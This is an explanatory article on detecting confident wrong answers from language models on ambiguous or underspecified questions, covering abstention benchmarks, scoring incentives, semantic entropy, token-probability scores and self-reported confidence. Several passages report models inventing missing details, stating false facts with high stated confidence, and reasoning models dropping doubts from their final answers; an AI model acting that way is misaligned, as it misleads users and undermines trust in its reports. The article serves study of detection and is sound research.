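# Detecting confident wrong answers from language models when the input is ambiguous or incomplete

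## What is a test-time hallucination detector, and when is an input ambiguous or underspecified?

A test-time hallucination detector is a procedure that scores the answers of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, while the model is in use. Software or a human reader can then hold back the answers most likely to be wrong. Wrong answers usually read just like right ones, so a detector uses evidence other than the wording, such as how much the answer changes when the model gets the same question again.

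Sometimes a model's answers vary because the question is ambiguous. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway voiced the snake, Kaa, in Disney's 1967 cartoon, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 remake. A model that names Holloway on one run and Johansson on the next may have learned the casts badly, but it may also know both casts perfectly and be answering about a different film each time.

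### How a model produces an answer

Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network transforms these vectors in turn, and the vectors at each layer are the model's hidden states. The model uses the last layer's output to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A selection rule then picks one. The greedy rule takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

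Suppose, using invented figures, that after the Jungle Book question the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the token that begins "Sterling" and 0.3 to the one that begins "Scarlett". Over many sampled runs, it will name Holloway about six times in ten and Johansson about three. Greedy decoding will name Holloway every time, so a reader who sees only that output can't tell that the model also gave Johansson a substantial probability.

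No step in this loop checks a fact. The probabilities measure how likely one piece of text is to follow another, and a false name fits into a well-formed sentence as easily as a true one. Language models have no built-in way to tell where their knowledge ends (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025, *The Map of Misbelief*). In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who is probably fictional. It named *The Ultimate Guide to Cooking for One*, which an internet search did not find. When they asked how confident it was, its reply was an apology and a different title, *The Jewish Cookbook*, which is by Leah Koenig.

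Asking the model how sure it is does not solve the problem, because the model generates that reply the same way it generates its answers. In another of the survey's examples, a model gives a wrong figure for the record low temperature in Antarctica and then rates itself "100% confident". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make such guesses because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

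### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is an answer presented as fact that is false or that the supplied text does not support. An answer can have one of these faults without the other. For example, if a user asks for an answer from a passage that dates the founding of Google to 2001, a model that replies "1998" gives the correct year but contradicts the passage. Hajji and colleagues, who give this example, call an error against the supplied text intrinsic. They call an error extrinsic when the model misstates or invents something about the world.

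*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses the more common labels, faithfulness and factuality. Its faithfulness errors also include answers that ignore an instruction or contradict their own reasoning. Hajji and colleagues dislike these labels because they conflate where an error came from with the standard used to judge it. Whatever the labels, the distinction matters for detection. A detector can catch an error against supplied text by comparing the answer with that text, but to catch an error of general knowledge it needs facts from elsewhere or signs that the model is uncertain.

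Many detectors target only some kinds of hallucination. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) target what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They measure arbitrariness with semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers over groups of equal meaning. A model that gives the same false answer on every run is hallucinating but not confabulating in this sense.

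### Four kinds of difficult input

An ambiguous question, such as the Jungle Book question, has more than one reasonable reading, and the readings have different answers. A clarification is a rewording that leaves only one of those readings. Under Tang and colleagues' exact definition, the rewording must have a single answer, and that answer must be among those the original question allows. "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" meets both conditions. Asking who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film meets only the first, because the original question doesn't ask about Mowgli.

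Tang and colleagues treat two clarifications as equivalent when they lead to the same answer, even if they are worded differently. Readings and answers therefore correspond one to one, provided every correct answer has at least one clarification that leads to it. If the same actor had voiced the snake in both films, the question would still not specify which film it meant, but the answer would be the same either way.

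The inputs people type are often ambiguous. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, are ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a standard quiz collection, are ambiguous, even though trivia enthusiasts write more carefully than people searching Google.

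An underspecified input omits something needed to fix the right answer. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a user who tells a shopping agent "find me a shirt" without mentioning colour or size. The request is easy to understand but contains too little to act on. Underspecification overlaps with ambiguity, since the Jungle Book question also omits which film is meant. Other ambiguities come from the wording. Staliūnaitė and colleagues take an example from the AmbigQA dataset, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", where the answer could be "dyslexia" or "anagram". In all these cases it makes sense to ask the user what they meant, and many researchers do not separate the two categories.

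A question can be clear and still be unanswerable from the given text. Suppose we give a model a passage about the songs in the 1967 film, with no cast list, and ask it to say who voiced the snake using only that passage. "Sterling Holloway" would be true but unsupported, like the founding date of Google above. Rewording the question would not help, so the model should abstain (decline to answer) and say that the passage doesn't name the actor. Researchers often test for this with SQuAD-v2, a set of passages paired with questions, half of which have no answer in their passage.

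Some questions are open to several correct answers, such as "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert," from *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026). A model that names a camel on one run and a scorpion on the next has made no mistake and has no reason to ask for clarification. The Jungle Book question also has more than one correct answer, so counting correct answers does not distinguish the two cases. Any correct answer to the desert question will satisfy any asker, whereas "Sterling Holloway" is the wrong answer for someone who has just watched the 2016 film. *MAQA* (2024), a benchmark of more than 2,000 questions that require several answers, rests on a similar distinction, because an ambiguous question mostly still calls for one answer.

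Papers use the word "ambiguous" inconsistently. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) contrasts two medical questions. The question of which hormone someone with type 1 diabetes lacks has one correct answer, insulin. The question of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes has several plausible answers that are not equally likely: metformin, sulfonylureas or DPP-4 inhibitors. The paper calls the medication question ambiguous, meaning that no clarification can remove the ambiguity. This fits a general question about treatments, which has several correct answers. But when a particular patient asks, the question seems underspecified, because a doctor would want to know about the patient's other conditions and drugs before naming a medication. The same question can therefore be ambiguous or underspecified depending on who is asking and why.

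### Input uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

Statisticians have long distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Input uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the question or from chance in the world, and would remain even for a fully informed answerer. For example, no amount of training data would let a model predict a fair coin toss. Knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training could remove it. Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2 and got 6, but the correct digit is 5. (The root begins 1.41421356, so 6 is the eighth digit, and also the seventh if the root is rounded to seven places.) This is entirely knowledge uncertainty, because the question has one answer, which anyone can compute.

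A detector of wrong answers is mostly meant to detect knowledge uncertainty. Kang and colleagues link this uncertainty closely to hallucination, because a model that has to answer a question beyond its knowledge is more likely to fabricate an answer. The Jungle Book question can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Even a person who knows every film's cast cannot tell which film the asker means. A model may also have learned nothing about the 2016 cast, and so can give only one correct name. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish the ambiguity of a question from the part of that ambiguity that a given model can act on.

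The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty suits tasks with a fixed input, such as labelling a photograph. It suits conversation less well, because a chatbot can ask for missing information. If it asks "Which film?" and the user answers "the 2016 one", an uncertainty that looked irreducible has disappeared. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that there is no right way to classify this uncertainty, because it is irreducible, and so aleatoric, when the user first asks, but reducible, and so epistemic, over the whole exchange. They follow an older engineering argument, by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, that the labels depend on which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. For conversation, Kirchhof and colleagues propose a separate category, underspecification uncertainty, for whatever the user has left out.

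The definitions can conflict even when nobody asks a follow-up question. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two, like someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails. Some statisticians define knowledge uncertainty as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, so they consider it to be at its maximum here, because the two hypotheses predict opposite results. Others define it by the number of remaining hypotheses, so they consider it close to zero.

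The terms are still useful, and Kirchhof and colleagues want to keep them as shorthand, as long as each author defines them. Tomov and colleagues do so by excluding any ambiguity that a clarification could resolve. This simplifies the theory, but it means their "aleatoric uncertainty" covers the desert animal example and leaves out the Jungle Book question as people normally ask it.

### What a detector does, and what it can read

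"Test-time" means after training, when the model is answering users. A detector computes an uncertainty score, a number meant to rise with the chance of error, and flags whatever scores above a threshold. Some detectors score a question together with a particular answer, while others score the question alone, which they can do before the model writes anything. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) treats the decision to flag as a statistical test, where the goal is a low false alarm rate and high detection power.

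To compare detectors without first choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, so a detector at 0.8 ranks about eight in ten such pairs correctly. Researchers also report other measures, partly because AUROC only measures how well a detector ranks answers and doesn't help choose a threshold.

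"Without retraining" means that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Training a large model is expensive, and most organisations that use one cannot change its weights. They can still run it several times on the same question, reword the question, or have a second model check the answer. The definition excludes further training that teaches the model to ask better questions, as well as training several copies to see where they disagree.

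How much of the model a detector can see depends on the access its operator has.

| Access | What the detector reads | Typical use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (black box) | The written answers, from one run or several | Compare repeated answers, or ask the model for a confidence figure | Extra runs cost time and money; stated confidence tends to be too high |
| Token probabilities (grey box) | The probability of each token in the answer | Treat improbable answers as suspect | Many commercial services withhold the figures |
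| Hidden states (white box) | The vectors inside the network | Look for internal patterns that accompany errors | Requires the model's internals, which closed services do not expose |
| Other models or documents | A second model's verdict, or reference texts | Check the answer against something outside the model | The second model may err; the documents may lack the fact |

Matsnev's comparison of detector families lists repeated sampling as unusable with closed commercial services, whereas Li and colleagues count it among the black-box methods. Li and colleagues are right about access, since anyone who can send a question once can send it ten times. The real constraint is the number of runs, especially for agents, which are programs in which a model takes many steps towards a goal. Ten runs per question may be tolerable for a chatbot, but ten runs at each step of a fifty-step task add up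 to five hundred.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input and predicts some property, such as whether the model's answer is correct. Probes are a borderline case of "without retraining" because fitting one leaves the language model unchanged but requires labelled examples. Matsnev classifies such methods as training-based for that reason. Hajji and colleagues warn that these detectors do well on data similar to their training examples but often generalise poorly to other data. Methods that involve no training may still need some labels. Li and colleagues, for example, set their threshold using a small set of questions the model is known to answer correctly.

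## Why do language models answer when they should ask or decline?

A detector would have fewer wrong answers to catch if models asked "Which film?" or said when a passage doesn't name the actor. They can do both, but they usually just answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured this behaviour in 20 language models with more than 35,000 prompts. In one example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't given, so a model that names a dose has made up a weight. A safe reply asks for the weight or explains why it matters.

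### What AbstentionBench found

The prompts come from 20 datasets, which Kirichenko and colleagues sort into six situations that call for abstention. In two of them, information is missing because the background lacks a key detail or the question leaves the user's intention unclear, as the Jungle Book question does. The other four are questions with no known answer, false premises, matters of opinion, and events too recent for the training data. To get more prompts with missing details, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in maths and science problems and removed the patient histories from a set of medical questions. The datasets also include answerable questions, which would expose a model that declined everything.

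A second language model judged whether each reply counted as abstention, and its verdicts matched human labels 88% of the time. The definition of abstention was broad and included saying "I don't know", asking a clarifying question, giving a clear caveat, or covering every reading. The benchmark therefore can't show how often models ask rather than decline, but a model that fails it has given a plain answer with no warning.

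Results varied enormously between datasets. The models abstained on almost all of one set of questions about unknowable things, such as future events, but on almost none of the medical questions that lacked a patient history. Average abstention hardly changed with model size, from the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to the largest (405 billion).

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. It fell even on maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The researchers also cut off one model's working at different lengths, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more working, the model solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat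 on one set of incomplete maths problems and fell on another. Models often invented the missing information in their working. In other cases, the working included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models detect that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so.

The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with few additional needless refusals. So part of the failure is default behavior that a prompt can change, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the models' underlying reasoning about uncertainty.

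### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model may answer an ambiguous question without asking for clarification even when it can recognise the ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models the same 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which the dataset's annotators had marked as ambiguous. The models had to answer each question under one instruction and judge whether it was ambiguous under another. GPT-4o correctly identified 80.3% of the ambiguous questions, but it asked for clarification on only 0.5% of them when it had to answer.

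The gap is real, but the 80.3% figure overstates how well GPT-4o recognised ambiguity, because it also called 61.9% of the unambiguous questions ambiguous. It judged about 65% of questions ambiguous even after annotators had rewritten them to remove an ambiguity. Its accuracy, averaged over the ambiguous and unambiguous questions, was 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the ten models on this measure, at 62%. Some of the labels may be wrong, since Tang and colleagues found AmbigQA's annotations incomplete often enough to make a cleaner version. Even so, if GPT-4o asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would do so for most clear questions.

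Models sometimes asked for clarification even when the question was unambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often on the ambiguous questions, at 4.9%, but it asked on 5.4% of the unambiguous ones. Su and Cardie's instruction to answer directly may also have lowered these rates.

Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made most models more accurate and even less likely to ask. With the passages, GPT-4o identified only 62.4% of the ambiguous questions and stopped asking about them altogether. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the mere presence of a passage as a sign that the question is answerable. That would be a problem for the many products that look up documents before answering, because a passage about the 1967 film doesn't show which film the user meant.

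*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task through dialogue also rarely asked about ambiguous wording, and acted on an assumption instead. Language models sometimes asked in the same situations. Guessing is reasonable when a partner can see the mistake and correct it, but the dog's owner may have no way to notice a wrong dose.

### How often current models guess

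Su and Cardie's models are several generations old. For current models, the clearest figures concern factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a quiz from a firm that benchmarks AI models, with questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

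The rate excludes correct answers. It is the share of the remaining responses in which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Each rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42%, and it was wrong on about 5% of all questions.

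The 11% rate is for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort. At medium effort, its rate was 4%. This fits the AbstentionBench result on longer reasoning, but one model at two settings is weak evidence.

This test covers missing knowledge rather than ambiguity, since Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the ambiguous questions when it updated the quiz. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% therefore shows that the model seldom guesses when it doesn't know a fact, but not whether it would ask which Jungle Book film someone meant. The evidence on how models handle ambiguity is mostly impressions. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

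### The scoring incentive

Kalai and colleagues explain guessing in two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They compare generating valid statements with a task that looks easier, telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, with a classifier that accepts any statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

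model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Both subtracted terms are small for something like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

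This explains errors about obscure facts, but not why a model whose training data included both Jungle Book cast lists many times still fails to ask which film the user means.

In the second stage, developers refine the model and compare it with its rivals. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model scores better by guessing whenever it has some chance of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited benchmarks that score this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

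Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

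In an invented example, two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. One declines the remaining 30, while the other guesses on all 30 and gets 6 right and 24 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold t | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 70 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 70 | 4 |

Under ordinary marking the guesser ranks higher, although it has stated 24 falsehoods and its rival none.

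The incentive to answer is even stronger for ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie describe a lenient measure that accepts an answer if it fits any reading of the question, so a model that knows both casts gets full marks for "Sterling Holloway" and nothing for "Which film?". Penalties for wrong answers don't change this, because an answer that fits either film is marked correct. They matter only if the marker knows which film the asker meant. If 60% of askers mean the 1967 film, "Sterling Holloway" earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points at t = 0.75, so the model scores higher by not answering. Even then, a test that ends after one reply gives a clarifying question the same zero as "I don't know". To reward asking, the test has to supply the user's reply and mark the model's next response.

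### Evidence for and against the incentive argument

AbstentionBench comes closest to testing the incentive argument directly. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention in Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of refinement. Abstention mostly rose through the first two stages, in which the model imitates example replies and then learns from preferences between replies. It fell in the third stage, which rewards the model when an automatic check finds its answer correct, as the argument predicts.

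Prompts with missing background were an exception to this pattern. Models abstained on them far less often after the first stage, in which models copy examples and nobody scores their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included too few such prompts. For a question like the dog owner's, a gap in the training data may therefore matter at least as much as the scoring.

Shared incentives also can't explain why hallucination rates differ so much among current models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their models' rates range from 4% to 59%, so the developers' training choices must matter a good deal. Rates can fall quickly. On an earlier version of the quiz, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

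A defender of the argument could reply that the incentives have begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a score that adds a point for a correct answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, which is Kalai and colleagues' formula with t = 0.5. But a model that knows enough can lead even that ranking while guessing freely. Claude Fable 5.2 has the top net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have been wrong on about 12%, more than half of those it didn't get right. The firm's overall index gives a weight of 5% to avoiding hallucination and 10% to accuracy on the same quiz.

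Penalties also work only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 95% sure of a false answer will give it at any threshold below 0.95. Telling an existing model when to hold back is not enough either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Human raters, as well as benchmarks, are a source of reward in training. Su and Cardie suggest that these raters may find a direct answer more helpful than a question. That would explain models' reluctance to ask about ambiguity better than exam-style marking does, but it remains a hypothesis because their experiment didn't vary the raters or the reward.

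### How familiarity can switch off a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the processes inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that determine whether it answers a factual question. They worked with features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features promotes replies like "I can't answer that" and is active by default when a user asks something. A second group responds to familiar names and suppresses the first.

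When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features that respond to familiar names suppress the refusal features, and the model answers "basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the familiarity features, so the refusal features stay active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features during the question about Batkin, the model answered that he played chess. This is evidence that the familiarity features help cause the model to answer, rather than only correlating with its answers.

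Errors arise when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. According to the researchers, his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model lacked information about which papers were his.

The same mechanism could plausibly affect ambiguous questions, which are often about famous things. *The Jungle Book* is familiar partly because Disney made two films of it, and those films also make the title ambiguous, so an ambiguous title would also tend to suppress the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test this, and their evidence covers a handful of prompts in one model. Familiarity suppresses the reply "I don't know", which is the wrong response to an ambiguous question anyway. They found no mechanism that counts how many readings a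 question has, so their work may explain why a model answers but not why it doesn't ask for clarification.

### Models that know only one reading

A model that has learned only the 2016 cast has no answer to consider other than Scarlett Johansson. Tang and colleagues found that larger models could give more of the valid answers to AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, but even the strongest model they tested fell well short of the full set. Under their rule for choosing a response, a model that knows only one valid answer should give it.

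The user may still have meant the other film. A model could ask which one the user meant without being able to name either cast, if it had been trained to recognize that a film title without a year often could refer to either an original or a remake. Tang and colleagues' definition excludes this ability because it counts only the readings a model can answer.

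## How do detectors judge an answer from the output alone?

Many detectors use only the text of the model's answers and, where the service supplies them, the token probabilities. For example, the question "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" specifies the film, so it has one answer. If the model gives different names on different runs, the cause is a gap in its knowledge rather than ambiguity in the question.

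### Token probabilities

A language model computes token probabilities as it generates an answer, so a detector that uses them needs almost no extra computation. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains how these probabilities can help identify false answers, using two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one, probably because its training text mentioned Messi many times. After "John Smith is a", it gives many professions similar, low probabilities, and the one it picks is likely to be false.

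The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the question and the tokens already written. Software adds logarithms instead of multiplying:

log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L,

where L is the number of tokens. A low total suggests an error, but every additional token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, even if the longer one just puts the same name into a full sentence.

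Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the total by L, so both answers get the same score. Perplexity is exp(−average log-probability), which puts the same average on a different scale, and is 1.11 for both answers. Farquhar and colleagues note that length normalisation has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

An average can also hide a single low-probability token. In the false answer "The actor who voiced Kaa was Sebastian Cabot", the model may give a low probability only to the token that starts the name. Some detectors therefore score an answer by its lowest token probability. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, found that this score did well on NQ-Open, a set of Google queries, but poorly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

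Mean token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model didn't choose. At each position, the detector computes

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and then it averages H over the answer. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If a single rival has the other half, the entropy is 1 bit. If 32 rivals share it equally, the entropy is 3.5 bits. Commercial services return at most a few candidates for each position, so in practice the sum is usually incomplete.

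These scores all depend on how the model happened to word one answer. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoCoA* that a model can express the same fact in many ways, with very different probabilities. A low score may mean that the model is unsure of the fact, or only that the fact can be phrased in many ways.

### Comparing repeated answers

A detector can avoid token probabilities by running the model several times and checking whether the answers agree. Manakul and colleagues' SelfCheckGPT does this for long answers, one sentence at a time. It draws 20 more answers from the same prompt. In one version, a language model reads each new answer and decides whether it supports the sentence being checked. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 of the 20 answers fail to support a person's stated birthplace, that sentence scores 0.75.

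Four other versions make the comparison differently. One uses a classifier trained to recognise contradictions, and another compares word embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). A third uses multiple-choice questions about the answer, and the fourth fits a simple word-frequency model to the samples.

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were accurate. On a precision-recall measure of finding inaccurate sentences, random guessing scored 73.0, GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83.2, and SelfCheckGPT scored considerably higher still. But because most of the sentences contained errors, the test is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a current model that is mostly right. The method also takes a lot of computation. Checking a typical eight-sentence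 passage against 20 samples takes 160 comparisons, on top of generating the samples.

Agreement between sampled answers also depends on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks its most probable tokens. Kang and colleagues warn that the answers will then agree whether or not the model has learned the fact.

### Semantic entropy step by step

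Semantic entropy turns the disagreement among short answers into one number. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps.

1. **Sample.** The detector runs the model on the same question several times, for example ten.
2. **Group by meaning.** It puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, that is, if neither could be true while the other was false. A language model or a smaller trained classifier makes this decision, with the question in view, because "Sterling Holloway" only states a fact as a reply to something. Each new answer needs comparing with just one member of each existing group.
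3. **Compute the entropy of the groups.** The detector estimates the probability P(c) of each group c and computes SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c).

The standard version calculates P(c) by adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. A discrete version counts the answers instead, so it needs only their text. Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well.

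Suppose, in an invented example, that a model answers the question about the 1967 film ten times. Six answers name Sterling Holloway, three name Sebastian Cabot, who in fact voiced the panther, and one names George Sanders, who voiced the tiger. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits.

If all ten answers name Holloway, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0 bits. Ten different names would give 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples.

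The score is useful because the detector groups answers by meaning. Ten answers that all name Holloway in different words have an entropy of 0. Counting each wording separately would give them an entropy of 3.32 bits, the same as ten different names.

Grouping can separate answers that mean the same thing or combine answers that differ. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which "1998" and "1 October 1998" landed in different groups, which made a correct answer look doubtful. In their account of the method for general readers, the software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames. They advise users to look at real examples from their own application before using the method.

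The score also describes the question rather than any one answer. In the invented example, it is 1.30 bits whether the user sees "Holloway" or "Cabot". A detector with a threshold of 1 bit would flag either answer, although "Holloway" is correct.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that about five samples are enough, and estimate that generating and comparing them takes roughly ten times as much computation as producing a plain answer.

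### The original experiments

Farquhar and colleagues published their main results in *Nature* in 2024. They tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google queries and school maths. They removed the reference passages that came with some of the questions, because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. For each question they drew ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one at temperature 0.1 to mark as right or wrong.

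Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, and its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.691. P(True), which asks the model about its own answer, averaged 0.698, and a probe trained on the model's final hidden state averaged 0.687. The probe did even worse on types of question that its training set didn't include, whereas semantic entropy needs no training set.

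They also adapted the method to longer text. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. Software split the biographies into 150 factual claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the detector computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The discrete version ranked false claims above true ones better than P(True) did. But when each method discarded the fifth of the claims it rated most likely to be false, the claims that P(True) kept were slightly more accurate.

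Semantic entropy is meant to detect wrong answers that vary between samples. The researchers give the example of a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, which sometimes names the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a similar one, KRAS G12D. They argue that such errors are a large share of the total, because semantic entropy did better than a probe that could in principle detect other kinds of error too. But that probe may have been weak, which would undermine the argument. In a later comparison by Kang and colleagues, a different probe beat semantic entropy on both trivia and maths with Llama 3 8B.

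### Asking the model for its confidence

The confidence a model states tends to be too high, but a detector can still use it to rank answers as long as it is lower, on average, when the answer is wrong.

Methods differ in how they prompt a model for its confidence. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model is given the question with its own full answer and rates its confidence from 0 to 100. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) covers three formats in which the model gives its answer and confidence together: one answer with a number, two candidate answers with a probability for each, or a total probability of 1 divided among several candidates and "None of the above". Having to name a second candidate may lower an inflated figure, because a model that gives only one answer can ignore the alternatives.

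P(True) replaces the stated number with a token probability. The detector gives the model the question and the proposed answer, and prompts it to label the answer true or false. The detector then reads the probability the model assigns to "True", regardless of which word the model would write. This requires only one short extra run, but the service has to supply token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues used a version that needs more computation, in which the model first received all its sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples.

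Both methods can fail badly on hard problems. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini solved hardly any of 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. It gave a usable confidence figure for only three of the problems, and those three figures averaged 92%. On 50 graduate-level science questions, agreement between samples tracked correctness slightly better than stated confidence or P(True) did, but 50 questions are too few to rank the three measures.

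### Asking a judge

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a question and a proposed answer and rates whether the answer is correct. Bouchard and Chauhan allow it three replies, "Correct", "Incorrect" and "I am not sure", which they score as 1, 0 and 0.5. The judge can be the model that gave the answer, in a fresh conversation, or a different model. It is quick because it needs no token probabilities or repeated answers. But with only three possible scores, many answers tie, and an operator has few thresholds to choose from.

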